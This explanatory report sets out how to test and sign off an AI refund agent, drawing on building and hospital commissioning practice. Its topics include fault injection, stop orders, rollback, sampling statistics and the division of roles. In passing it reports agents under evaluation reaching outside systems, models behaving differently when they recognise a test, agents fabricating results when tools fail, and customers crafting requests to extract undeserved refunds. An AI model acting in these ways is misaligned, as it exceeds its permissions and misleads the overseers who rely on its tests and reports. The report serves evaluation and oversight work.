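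The remedy is for the payment system to support idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a unique label on a request, and the service carries out a request with a given key only once, however many copies arrive. When Li made keys available for every action, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining cases came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the second. The way a tool describes its keys can also affect which key an agent uses. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly all 40 times. A tester should therefore use the tool descriptions that the shop has installed.

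A refund tool that simply sends a stated amount to a card can pay twice. In Li's sandbox, however, refunding the same charge a second time had no further effect, so the tester needs to find out which kind of tool the shop has. The tester should also check the ledger again some hours later, in case a delayed payment has arrived.

Besides preventing a double payment, somebody has to establish whether the customer was paid at all. Xu interrupted the software at set points and compared several configurations. The full version produced no repeated actions in 200 trials, compared with 117 in 200 for each of the simpler ones. Removing the step that checks with the outside system what happened still produced no duplicates, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action. The full version was also slower, handling about one-seventh as many actions as the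 simplest, and when Xu blocked its evidence records, it left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. A shop that handles a few hundred refunds a day could easily accept the slower speed, but it would need staff to clear up the unresolved cases.

**Stale data.** A staff member refunds an order by hand in the morning, and the tester makes the order lookup return the previous day's record, which shows no refund. The customer then asks the agent for a refund. If the agent pays again, it fails the test, even if it had no way to detect the first refund. When Li's agents checked a lost confirmation against records that lagged by only two or three minutes, they duplicated the action in 13.4% of runs, compared with 0.8% when the records were up to date.

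The tester can vary the fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven kinds, including contradictory evidence and partial responses, and separately replaces correct tool output with a plausible wrong answer. The wrong answer is the hardest for an agent to handle because no error message appears. Faults also differ in whether a retry can succeed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, while a refused permission stays refused. An agent that treats these two faults the same way will either waste the customer's time retrying refusals or leave work undone by giving up at the first timeout.

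To test a stop order, the tester queues fifty small refunds, lets the agent begin, and orders it to stop at a moment the agent could not predict. The tester then measures the time from the order to the last payment in the ledger. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluator METR described how OpenAI agents under evaluation reached outside systems in July 2026. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This claim is useful because anyone with access can check it by timing a halt.

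However, 35 seconds may be too long for the shop, since an agent issuing one refund every five seconds could send seven more in that time. The figure also applies to the model's output, and stopping the model does not stop a payment request that has already been sent. The shop therefore needs its own limit, such as no new payments more than ten seconds after the stop order. It may also have to disable the agent's payment credentials as well as stop the model. When the agent restarts, the tester checks that it neither repeats completed refunds nor skips the unfinished ones.

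**Rollback.** Staff first reinstall the agent's previous instructions, tools and memory, and the tester repeats the $99 and $101 orders to confirm that the old behaviour has returned. The tester then hides five wrong refunds among a hundred correct ones, asks staff to find and recover them, and records how many they find and how long it takes. Recovering money from a customer's card may require the customer's consent, so some of the five refunds may be unrecoverable. Li grades just as strictly, counting a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

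**Several failures at once.** The equivalent of a mains cut for an agent is to shut off the payment system and the staff queue together while fifty customers are waiting. The agent then cannot pass difficult cases to staff, the fallback that most of its other rules depend on. It should stop promising refunds, and an alert should reach somebody by a route that uses neither system. When the services return, each customer should be paid once. Random faults can produce combinations that the tester did not think of. If each step of a task has a 30% chance of a fault, a four-step task has a 76% chance of at least one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* fixes the random sequence in advance, which lets testers run two versions of an agent against the same faults.

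After the tests, the tester cancels the orders, removes the program that delayed responses, restores the credentials and deletes anything the agent stored about the test. For example, a memory that "payments often time out" could change how the agent treats real customers. If the shop repairs a fault, the tester repeats the whole set of tests, not just the one that failed. Because agents vary from run to run, the tester calculates the number of repetitions separately.

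### Where to run the tests

A shop has four places to run these tests. They differ in how much they can show and how much damage they can do.

| Place | What it can show | What it misses | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, with copies of the shop's systems | Responses to any fault, as often as the tester likes | Differences between the copies and the real systems | Almost none, if the isolation holds |
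| Shadow operation | Proposed decisions on real requests, next to those of staff | Anything that follows an action, such as a timeout or a customer's reply | Little, though the agent sees real customers' data |
| Marked test accounts in the live systems | Real permissions, payment records, stop orders and rollback | The variety of real customers | Stray payments and parcels, distorted sales figures |
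| Limited live release | Real customers and real consequences | Rare faults that don't happen to occur | Real losses, within whatever caps the shop sets |

The sandbox is the right place for dangerous or repetitive tests. Li could run 25,930 episodes only because no real customers were involved. The sandbox's weakness is that somebody has to build the copies, and a builder who doesn't know that the real order lookup lags by three minutes will leave out the lag.

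Shadow operation gives the agent strange requests that no tester would invent. The shop can compare the refund the agent proposes for each one with what its staff decided. But no money moves, so the shop can't find out whether the agent would pay a refund twice or how customers would have replied to the agent. After the agent's first proposed action, what happens begins to differ from what would have happened if the agent had acted.

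Marked test accounts are the closest match to commissioning on site, and for the refund agent they are probably the most neglected option. The shop places its own orders with its own cards, and they pass through the same payment system as everyone else's. The tester can learn only from these accounts that the live credentials permit more than those in the sandbox. The accounts need a mark so that the warehouse doesn't ship the goods and the accountants can remove the sales. The agent should not be able to see the mark, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

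A limited live release comes last. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, describes such a sequence. A new version goes through simulated cases, and then reviewers inspect every decision in the records, because an agent can reach the right outcome despite a bad reply along the way. If the version passes, it serves part of the live traffic while the old version serves the rest. The main measure at that point is customer satisfaction, which would be risky for refunds because customers are also satisfied when they get money they aren't owed. The shop would have to audit a sample of payments too. If the payment software limits the new version to $1,000 a day in total, the shop can't lose more than that in refunds each day, but the limit doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly turns away.

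### What current practice leaves out

Research on agents relies mostly on simulation. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 66.8% used simulated environments and 20.6% used real ones. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time. The review found plenty of work on blocking harmful actions but no unified specification for how an agent should stop safely, hand over to a person or degrade gracefully. It proposes measuring "time to safe stop", which the test with the fifty queued refunds would do. The paper counts don't reflect the quality of the research and are little guide to what companies do privately.

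Official guidance has similar gaps. Burugupalli and colleagues compared standards and regulations relevant to drug development and found broad agreement on assessing risk, keeping audit trails and controlling changes, but no minimum requirements for governing an agent's tool permissions or for reconstructing the steps it took. Without such requirements, the refund tests have no agreed standard for the permissions check, and a tester who finds a double payment may be unable to say why it happened.

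Companies seem to lean toward testing in live use. In 75% of the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), teams evaluated their agents without a set of benchmark tasks and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a small sample of 27 companies that make AI products. About 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product, about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. If researchers test mainly in simulation and companies mainly on their customers, few people are doing the deliberate fault tests in live systems that commissioning engineers would consider normal.

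### How far benchmark scores fall short

There would be less reason to test on site if scores from tests run elsewhere predicted live performance well. The evidence on whether they do is mixed and mostly indirect.

A score can mislead by leaving out the rest of the installation. Lu and colleagues built 94 tasks from the real work of seven companies and ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in different commercial agent products. It scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. A buyer who knew only the model's name could not have predicted which score to expect. Newer models would probably score higher in both products, but that alone wouldn't remove the difference.

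Scores also fall when conditions change. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents long engineering tasks with some test cases they can see and others they cannot. The three strongest models averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones, while agents had predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. But on five of the nine tasks where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The benchmark did not test live use, but it suggests that sandbox scores are good predictors only when the sandbox cases resemble the real ones, which testers can't fully know in advance.

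Real users make the problem harder. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 people put benchmark questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their own accounts, and the results differed meaningfully from those of the usual method, which questions a model with no memory of earlier conversations. The study tested chatbots, but an agent with a memory is exposed to the same effect. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) adds that people change what they ask when the model changes. If customers discover that a new refund agent handles complicated claims, they may send it more of them, and its success rate could fall even though it handles every type of claim better than the old one did. A test on last month's requests would not predict that drop. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers the computing systems that serve agents,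 treats live traffic as the benchmark after release because no recording fully matches it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), which reports on ten versions of an agent that answered questions about card deliveries for a company with a very large customer base. Versions that failed fewer offline tests also tended to get better satisfaction scores from real customers, so the offline tests were useful for deciding what to release. However, the paper covers one well-resourced company and one fairly narrow job, and this kind of correlation shows which version is better but not how often it goes wrong. A shop could reasonably use a sandbox to choose between two refund agents, but it would have to check its own ledger to learn whether the chosen agent pays the wrong person once a month or once a day.

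## How many test runs are enough

The number of test runs limits how small a failure rate a tester can detect. Engineers face a similar problem in any building with hundreds of identical units, and they handle it by testing only a sample.

### Sampling identical units

The US Environmental Protection Agency's specification *General Commissioning Requirements* (2007) includes a common rule for testing groups of identical units, the "20% Sampling—10% Failure Rule." The team tests a random 20% of the group, and never fewer than three units. If 10% of the sample fail, the team tests another 20%. If 10% of those fail too, it tests all the rest. When failures become so frequent that testing turns into troubleshooting, the commissioning provider can stop and send the contractor back to check the remaining units.

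In an office with 100 air terminals, the boxes that regulate airflow to each room, the first sample is 20 terminals, and two failures trigger a second sample. EPA allows sampling only for equipment that is neither critical nor needed to protect life. Units with different control sequences don't count as identical, though a small difference in size doesn't matter. Contractors must still complete the installation checklist for every unit.

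Hospital commissioning uses larger samples. Infrastructure BC's *Appendix 3H Commissioning* (2021), part of the contract for a hospital in Burnaby, Canada, sets a sampling rate for each kind of equipment. The commissioning authority watches contractors test 25% of the lighting controls and intrusion alarms, 50% of the air terminals, and all of the air handlers, smoke dampers, nurse-call systems and panic buttons. The contract uses the same 10% threshold for widening a sample.

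These rules give weaker assurance than they may seem to. If 10 of the 100 office terminals were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include fewer than two faulty ones about 36% of the time, and the team would not widen the sample. Owners accept this because they have other protections. A column in the trade magazine Engineered Systems describes sampling as a financial decision, in which the owner leaves some faults for occupants and maintenance staff to find under warranty. GSA's *Sample scope for commissioning services* also includes up to two weeks of monitoring after the manual tests.

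Engineers also disagree about how to choose the units. EPA's rule calls for random selection, while a second column in Engineered Systems advises against it. The columnist would pick the terminals nearest to and furthest from the air handler, at least one for each control scheme, and some from each installer, and wouldn't tell the contractor which ones until the day of the test. Deliberate selection probably finds more faults, but only a random sample can be used to estimate the failure rate among untested units. Someone testing an agent could use both methods, as long as they calculate the failure rate from the random cases only.

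### What one pass is worth

A conventional control program gives the same commands whenever it receives the same readings in the same state. An economizer that closes its damper at 76°F today should do so next week if nobody changes the program and the hardware still works. Programmers also tend to copy one program into every terminal, so, as Engineered Systems points out, testing a sample soon exposes a mistake in the shared program. A sample is more likely to miss a fault in a single unit, such as a stuck valve or a miswired sensor.

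An agent can respond differently each time it is given the same task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Mirto and colleagues note that changes in planning and in which tools are available can also lead an agent to act differently from the same starting point. One pass shows that the agent can do the task, but an agent that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing a single test.

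*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three things that can vary between runs: the outcome, the path to it, and the cost. It notes that a varying path makes auditing harder even when the outcome is right. The calculations below count each run only as a pass or a fail. If a shop requires its agent to look up the order before paying, it therefore has to count a run as a failure when the agent pays first.

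### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, and that each run is independent of the others. Its chance of passing n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, that many runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time, which is why statisticians call it a 95% upper bound.

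| Runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

Three hundred test runs without a failure can't rule out nearly 100 failures a day at a busy company. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 500 runs on average has one-fifth the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. The tester can allow one failure and keep the 1% bound by increasing the number of runs from about 300 to 473. This raises the good agent's chance of passing from 55% to 76%.

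The tester has to choose between these two tests in advance. Suppose the tester plans 300 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 473, hoping to see no more. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% now passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, because it has had two chances. More extensions would raise that figure further. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin, with additional runs where results vary or mistakes have more serious consequences. For buildings, Engineered Systems similarly advises that the specification state what counts as a failure, how many failures widen the sample, and who pays for the extra tests.

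### Repeating the same case

The formula assumes that every run adds new information, but repeats of one case add less. If an agent misreads a particular customer's message once, it will probably misread it again. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation between 0, where repeats are as informative as new cases, and 1, where every repeat gives the same result. A standard rule from survey statistics converts the total into an equivalent number of independent runs:

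effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (repeats per case − 1) × correlation)

With 30 cases run 10 times each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs (300 ÷ 5.5). If all 300 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is then around 5% rather than 1%. This adjustment was designed for the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when no runs fail.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. They reset the simulated business between attempts, but a task that is hard for a model remains hard each time, so they kept all 20 attempts at a task together when calculating margins of error.

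Their figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of 10,140 attempts, with a standard error of 1.91 percentage points. If the attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.47 points. The attempts therefore provided about as much information as 610 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.8. The same calculation for Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, gives about 0.5.

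A tester with time for 300 runs therefore learns more about the overall failure rate from 300 different cases than from 30 cases repeated ten times. Repeats show whether the agent fails a given task every time or only sometimes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes and never. A deployer could give the agent the first group, investigate the second and keep the third for staff, since more attempts will not help there. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts.

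### How consistent current models are

Two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in consistency. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% on single attempts and Kimi-K3 scored 57.37%, a gap of 9 points. When they counted only the tasks that a model completed on all 20 attempts, the scores were 47.53% and 17.60%, a gap of 30 points. If Claude Opus 5 had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. Instead, its failures were confined to just over half the tasks, and it could be relied on for the rest. Kimi-K3's failures were spread over more tasks, so a deployer would find it harder to choose a safe set of work for it. Newer models have since overtaken both and would probably score higher.

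Strong models are also inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

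Some of this drop is arithmetic, because one mistake in 16 attempts fails the whole group. But GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries and still scored 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. Its score fell to 92.4% only when it also had to answer the variants. The researchers learned almost nothing new about this model by repeating a question, but they learned a good deal by changing it slightly. Across the 12 best models, the correlation between questions in the same group was only 0.09 to 0.20. For a refund agent, this suggests testing a complaint about a torn coat alongside one about a scratched lamp, rather than sending the coat complaint four times.

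Other models were less consistent across attempts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A single run will expose the first kind of failure but can easily miss the second.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores don't measure everyday error rates. They also tested models without tools, so the results describe the model rather than a complete agent. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. A refund agent that inspects photographs of damaged goods would be exposed to these mistakes, but a text-only one would avoid most of them. Human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried each question only once, so the study can't show that people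 are more consistent than models.

### Copies that share a flaw

Sampling works in buildings partly because different people install the units on different days, so testing 20 of 100 terminals gives the engineer 20 separate chances to find poor workmanship. But if the shop runs 50 copies of its refund agent before Christmas, they all use the same model and normally the same instructions. Testing ten copies on one set of requests is much like testing one copy ten times. If those requests don't include the situation that triggers a flaw, testing more copies won't reveal it.

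The consequences of a missed fault differ too. If the sample misses a stuck damper, one room gets too hot, whereas a flaw in the refund agent affects all 50 copies, which may make the same mistake on the same day.

Copies of an agent can still differ in their credentials, tool connections and stored memory. It makes sense to check those items on every copy, as EPA requires for installation checklists, and to spend the remaining effort testing a wider range of requests.

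Using a second model to check the first helps less than it would if their failures were unrelated. In that case, two models that each fail on 1% of requests would both fail on only one request in 10,000. But models from different companies often fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial questions in the study by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong attempts out of 108. The other three variants produced only 11 wrong attempts in total. The researchers had checked the failed variant for ambiguity, so bad wording probably doesn't explain the result. A second model may still catch many errors, but the tester has to measure how often the two fail together.

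### When real cases differ from the tests

Even with many independent runs, a bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Claude Opus 5 completed 80.71% of the retail tasks set by Li and colleagues and 49.95% of the booking tasks. A company whose test contained 90% retail and 10% booking tasks would expect a success rate of about 78%. If its real work had the opposite mix, the same agent would succeed about 53% of the time.

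Testing with past requests helps here too, provided that the tester draws them at random from recent ones. A deployer can also test each category separately and recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix changes, but showing a failure rate below 1% in each of five categories takes about 1,500 runs without a failure instead of 300.

Neither method accounts for people who choose their requests to make the agent fail. A 1% failure rate holds only if difficult cases arrive by chance. Once a fraudster finds a story that gets an undeserved refund, they can reuse it and tell others, and the failure rate for those requests may be close to 100%. Reports therefore need to give adversarial test results separately from the average.

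### Failures too rare to test for

The example requirements for the refund agent allowed a wrong amount in one refund in 1,000 and no payments to the wrong person. About 3,000 independent runs without a wrong amount would support the first requirement, but no number of runs can prove the second.

Even a slightly weaker requirement is impractical to verify. Suppose the company will accept one payment to the wrong person a year, and its agent makes 10,000 payments a day. That is one failure in 3.65 million payments. To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less often than that, the tester would need about 11 million runs without a failure. At an assumed ten cents each, the runs would cost $1.1 million, and someone would also have to write 11 million sufficiently different cases. Gathering the same evidence from live use would take three years without a failure, and the company would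 almost certainly change the agent in that time.

Testers can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous cases. If the agent could pay the wrong person only when two customers have the same name, and one request in 1,000 involved such customers, about 11,000 clean runs on those requests would support the same claim. However, this calculation assumes that no other kind of request can lead to a wrong payment, and the tests provide no evidence for that.

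It is better to limit what the agent can do, so that the tester has less to prove. A rule in the payment software, like a spending limit, holds however badly the agent reasons. If the software sends refunds only to the card used for the order, the tester can check that rule with a few well-chosen tests instead of running the agent 11 million times.

A cap on each refund has a similar effect. With a $100 cap and 10,000 refunds a day, a 1% rate of wrong refunds would cost at most $10,000 a day. The company can decide whether it could bear that loss while it gathers more evidence. If it can't, it can lower the cap or pay for more test runs. If it ran 3,000 tests and all were clean, the maximum daily loss would fall to about $1,000.

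Reversible actions also need less proof. If staff can cancel the agent's store credits the next morning, the company mainly has to worry about mistakes that nobody notices in time. But it can't take back an email that reveals a customer's address. Irreversible actions like this are the best candidates for human approval, especially if they are rare enough for staff to review each one properly.

Limits cover only the harms someone thought of, and they can hide how much the company depends on them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* addresses the second problem by recommending separate figures on the agent's attempts at prohibited actions that the controls blocked, and on how often and how quickly the system recovered from errors. Blocked attempts do little harm and should be more common than actual losses, so they give the company evidence much sooner. If the payment software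 blocks 40 payments to the wrong card in a month, the company knows that without this rule its agent would have sent money to the wrong card more than once a day.

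## Who tests, who signs off and what is handed over

In building commissioning, the contractor's technicians usually operate the equipment during a test, because they know it and their firm is liable if they damage it. But the contractor also gets paid sooner if the test passes, so the commissioning provider watches and records the result. The provider works for the owner and can recommend accepting the system, but the owner decides whether to accept it.

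### From a failed test to the handover

Suppose the economizer's outdoor damper opens to only 20% when the controller commands 100%. The provider enters the fault in the issues log, along with the requirement it violates, the firm that must fix it and a deadline. When the contractor reports that it has tightened the linkage, the provider tests the damper again and closes the entry only if it opens fully. Contracts often make the contractor pay for this second test, which gives it a reason to check its own work before the first. The owner may instead accept the fault, perhaps because the repair would delay the building's opening by a month. The provider then records that decision in the log so nobody later assumes the fault was overlooked.

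A hold point is meant to catch faults that must be found before work continues. In a liquid-cooled server hall, a sensible place for one is just before coolant reaches the computers, because a later test would find dirt in the pipes too late to keep it out of them. In its guidance on AI data centres, ASHRAE warns against rushing the cleaning and flushing of the pipes, because dirt can foul the plates that cool the chips and cause long delays.

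At handover, the operators receive the systems manual, which contains the owner's requirements, the design, the final settings, the test results and instructions for running and retesting the plant. They also need training, and according to ASHRAE, no number of training videos can replace watching the final tests and talking to the technicians who start the equipment. The owner therefore has to pay operators before the building earns any income.

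### Fees and deadlines

A provider that is independent of the contractor still depends on whoever hires it. If the contractor hires the provider, the provider could lose its next job by logging many issues. The owner can avoid that problem by hiring the provider directly, but the owner may also want the building to open on time.

The pressure can be especially strong on AI data centre projects. According to ASHRAE, customers are imposing larger penalties for late delivery, and builders start work with partly finished designs while equipment makers are still changing their products. Delays cut into commissioning because it comes at the end of the schedule, and operator training is often dropped altogether.

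ASHRAE's remedies include larger commissioning teams, a dedicated scheduler and handing over the building in smaller blocks. With smaller blocks, engineers can find a fault in the first one before contractors repeat it in the rest, but the construction and commissioning teams have to coordinate much more closely.

ASHRAE also recommends that the commissioning team help solve problems rather than simply report them and leave the repair to the contractor and the design engineer. This probably gets the hall open sooner, but it is harder to reconcile with independence because the provider may end up judging a repair it helped to devise. A large team could avoid this by having one engineer help with the repair and another witness the retest.

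### Accepting AI tools in hospitals

Hospitals are the closest working precedent for commissioning AI. After a regulator clears an image-reading tool for sale, a hospital checks whether the tool works with its own scanners and patients. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence in medicine* that these checks should follow the programmes hospitals already use for imaging devices: thorough tests on installation, a recorded baseline, regular monitoring and new tests after relevant changes. Medical physicists, who oversee the safety and performance of scanners and radiotherapy machines, would be a natural choice to lead the work. Many of the paper's authors come from medical physics and radiology, so they are partly recommending their own professions.

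Detailed instructions followed in IAEA's *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises hospitals on the medical use of radiation. It uses "commissioning" more narrowly than the building trade does, and separates it from acceptance:

- In acceptance, the physicist checks that the installed tool meets the manufacturer's specifications, using test cases that include the manufacturer's own.
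- In commissioning, the physicist and the doctors who will use the tool check that it meets the hospital's needs, using the hospital's own cases.

Both take place in a copy of the software environment, away from patient care. The commissioning cases should cover different scanners, patient groups and levels of difficulty, as well as new and experienced users. They must exclude every patient whose data was used to adjust the tool, because those cases would make the tool look better than it is. After the tool passes, staff move it into the clinical system and test it again, partly because doctors may have different permissions from the testers. The refund agent needs a live credentials check for the same reason.

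The IAEA does not set a minimum number of cases. It considers clear criteria hard to establish, and for some tools it suggests collecting about a year of past cases. For a simple yes-or-no measure, a hospital could at least use the formula in the previous section to calculate how large a failure rate its sample could miss.

The hospital then writes two sets of release notes. The technical notes cover installation, data handling and how to report errors. The clinical notes specify what the tool is for, which patients it suits, who may use it and who is responsible for it. Users practise on simulated cases that include the tool's known mistakes. They also train to read scans without it, in case it breaks down after they have lost the habit.

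The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers who makes the decision in more detail. A governance group with at least one doctor oversees each tool from selection to withdrawal. Its members should be impartial, so a manufacturer would not take part in discussions about deploying its own product. The "clinical champion" who asks for a tool should not belong to the group either. Before testing, the practice agrees on acceptable performance, and local experts then measure the tool against that standard with local data. The file for each tool includes its version, test results, training records and contact details. When it announced the document's approval, the American College of Radiology (2026) also listed "stop rules" among the things a site should define.

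For now, hospitals mostly sign off their own work. The college already recognises sites that follow its AI programme. *SIIM*, a conference report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, says formal accreditation is expected to be approved in spring 2027.

British guidance concentrates on what happens once a tool is in use. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists recommends that each department name someone to lead monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. Staff should report harmful incidents to the regulator themselves rather than rely on the vendor. British law requires hospitals to list the software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed.

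The guidance illustrates why the handover matters with the case of a hospital that uses an AI tool, approved only for adults, to move urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan but does not raise the alarm, assuming that the tool will flag it. The radiologist finds the bleeding several hours later. Nobody had made sure that the staff knew the tool's limits, though the tool had not malfunctioned. The department responds by automatically moving every child's head scan to the top of the list.

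These documents have limited force. The IAEA describes its recommendations as expert opinion rather than a consensus of its member states, and the American College of Radiology does not intend its document to set a legal standard of care. The Royal College of Radiologists acknowledges that monitoring requires equipment, expertise and money, which some hospitals may lack.

### What local checks have found

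The clearest example of a fault that no central approval could have caught comes from a hospital evaluation of a commercial tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports the evaluation, which covered clots found on scans ordered for other reasons. The researchers compared the tool's output with radiologists' reports on 5,523 scans, searching the reports for keywords and confirming the cases by hand.

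The tool had never analysed 1,179 of the scans, or 21%. Three patients in that group had clots, which the tool could not have found because the hospital's system did not initially send it their types of scan, such as heart and neck artery scans. The fault was like having a working ventilation unit in a building with some of the ducts unconnected. A test on selected images would have missed it because the tester would have fed the images straight to the tool.

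The tool also missed clots on scans it did analyse. It found 21 of 32, a sensitivity of 66%. Including the three cases it never received, it found 21 of 35, or 60%. With only 32 cases, the true sensitivity on analysed scans could plausibly be between about 48% and 80%, so the study is weak evidence about the algorithm. The small sample doesn't weaken the finding of a routing fault, since one missing connection is enough to prove it. False alarms were rare, at about six in 4,344 scans. Overall accuracy was 99.6%, which would have reassured anyone who didn't look at the missed clots separately.

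Good results on old cases can also fail to carry over to live ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. It detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and was nearly as good at clearing healthy women. The researchers then ran it in shadow operation at 12 sites, on 9,266 live cases, without letting it influence care. The live data differed enough from the old data that the AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting, so a hospital that relied only on the first test would have used the wrong threshold.

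*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found the largest disagreement. It compared one vendor's tool with radiologists' reports that independent radiologists had reviewed. The tool's output conflicted completely with the reports in 52% of cases and partly in another 32%. The researchers concluded that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not guarantee performance. However, their reference standard was also based on human readings, and they counted disagreements per examination, so the figures are not error rates in the usual sense.

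*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that accuracy also varied between centres, but its design could not show whether the patients, the equipment or something else was responsible. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies of AI in breast screening use a single site and one make of machine. Such studies can't detect these differences. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, therefore advises hospitals to test tools locally even if they have the CE mark that allows their sale in Europe. It rates the evidence for this advice as moderate, which seems fair. These studies show that local checks find faults, but not how many hospitals carry them out or how many patients benefit.

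### Differences between a scan reader and an agent

A deployer could copy much of the hospital procedure. It could test the developer's claims separately from whether the agent meets the deployer's needs, keep the vendor and the project's champion out of the decision, and train staff on known mistakes. The clot study also suggests that, before measuring how well the refund agent decides, the tester should check that every kind of request reaches it, including requests made by web form, by email or through the returns desk.

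The hospital tools are easier to validate, though. A clot detector checks one kind of image for one condition, and a biopsy or later scan can often show whether an imaging tool was right. A payment ledger can show that the refund agent paid the widow $80 for her late husband's coat, but not whether $80 was the right amount.

A doctor also checks the output of most imaging tools before it affects a patient's care. The American College of Radiology recommends that only people who can judge whether the output is correct use the tools, and defines a qualified user as someone licensed to read the images without AI. The shop bought its agent so that nobody would have to read the small refund requests. For those requests, the spending limits have to provide some of the protection that a radiologist provides in a hospital.

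The guidance mostly does not cover agents. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves language-model tools out of scope, although it wants staff to learn about them. The American document covers generative AI, but mainly recommends more oversight for it, such as review by an ethics board, rather than a particular test. It excludes software that only manages business processes, such as billing and scheduling, so neither document would cover an agent that a hospital used to refund patients. The IAEA also wrote its guidance for imaging tools, but considers it broadly applicable to other AI systems.

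### Dividing the work for a refund agent

The following division of roles is a proposal based on building and hospital practice.

| Role | Main work | Signs for | Hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the model and announces changes | The identity and published results of each version | Version name, test results, known weaknesses |
| Deployer | Writes the requirements, installs the agent and sets its permissions | Release of the agent and acceptance of any open faults | Rules, spending limits, names of those responsible |
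| Outside tester | Writes the test procedures, watches the tests and keeps the issues log | The accuracy of the test record | Results, open issues, conditions nobody tested |
| Operator | Handles escalated cases and stops the agent when necessary | Completion of training | Incident reports and requests for new tests |

The team that installed the agent has the same role as the contractor in building commissioning. It knows the tools and can run the tests, while the outside tester watches and checks the payment ledger. If a hired firm built the agent, that firm should not choose or pay the tester.

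"Outside" means outside the team that wants the agent released. A large company might hire a specialist firm, while a small shop could ask its accountant, who can recognize a wrong payment and gains nothing from an early launch. The accountant would probably need technical help with testing faults such as delayed confirmations. Whoever does the work should report to someone other than the project's manager, and their fee should not depend on the agent passing.

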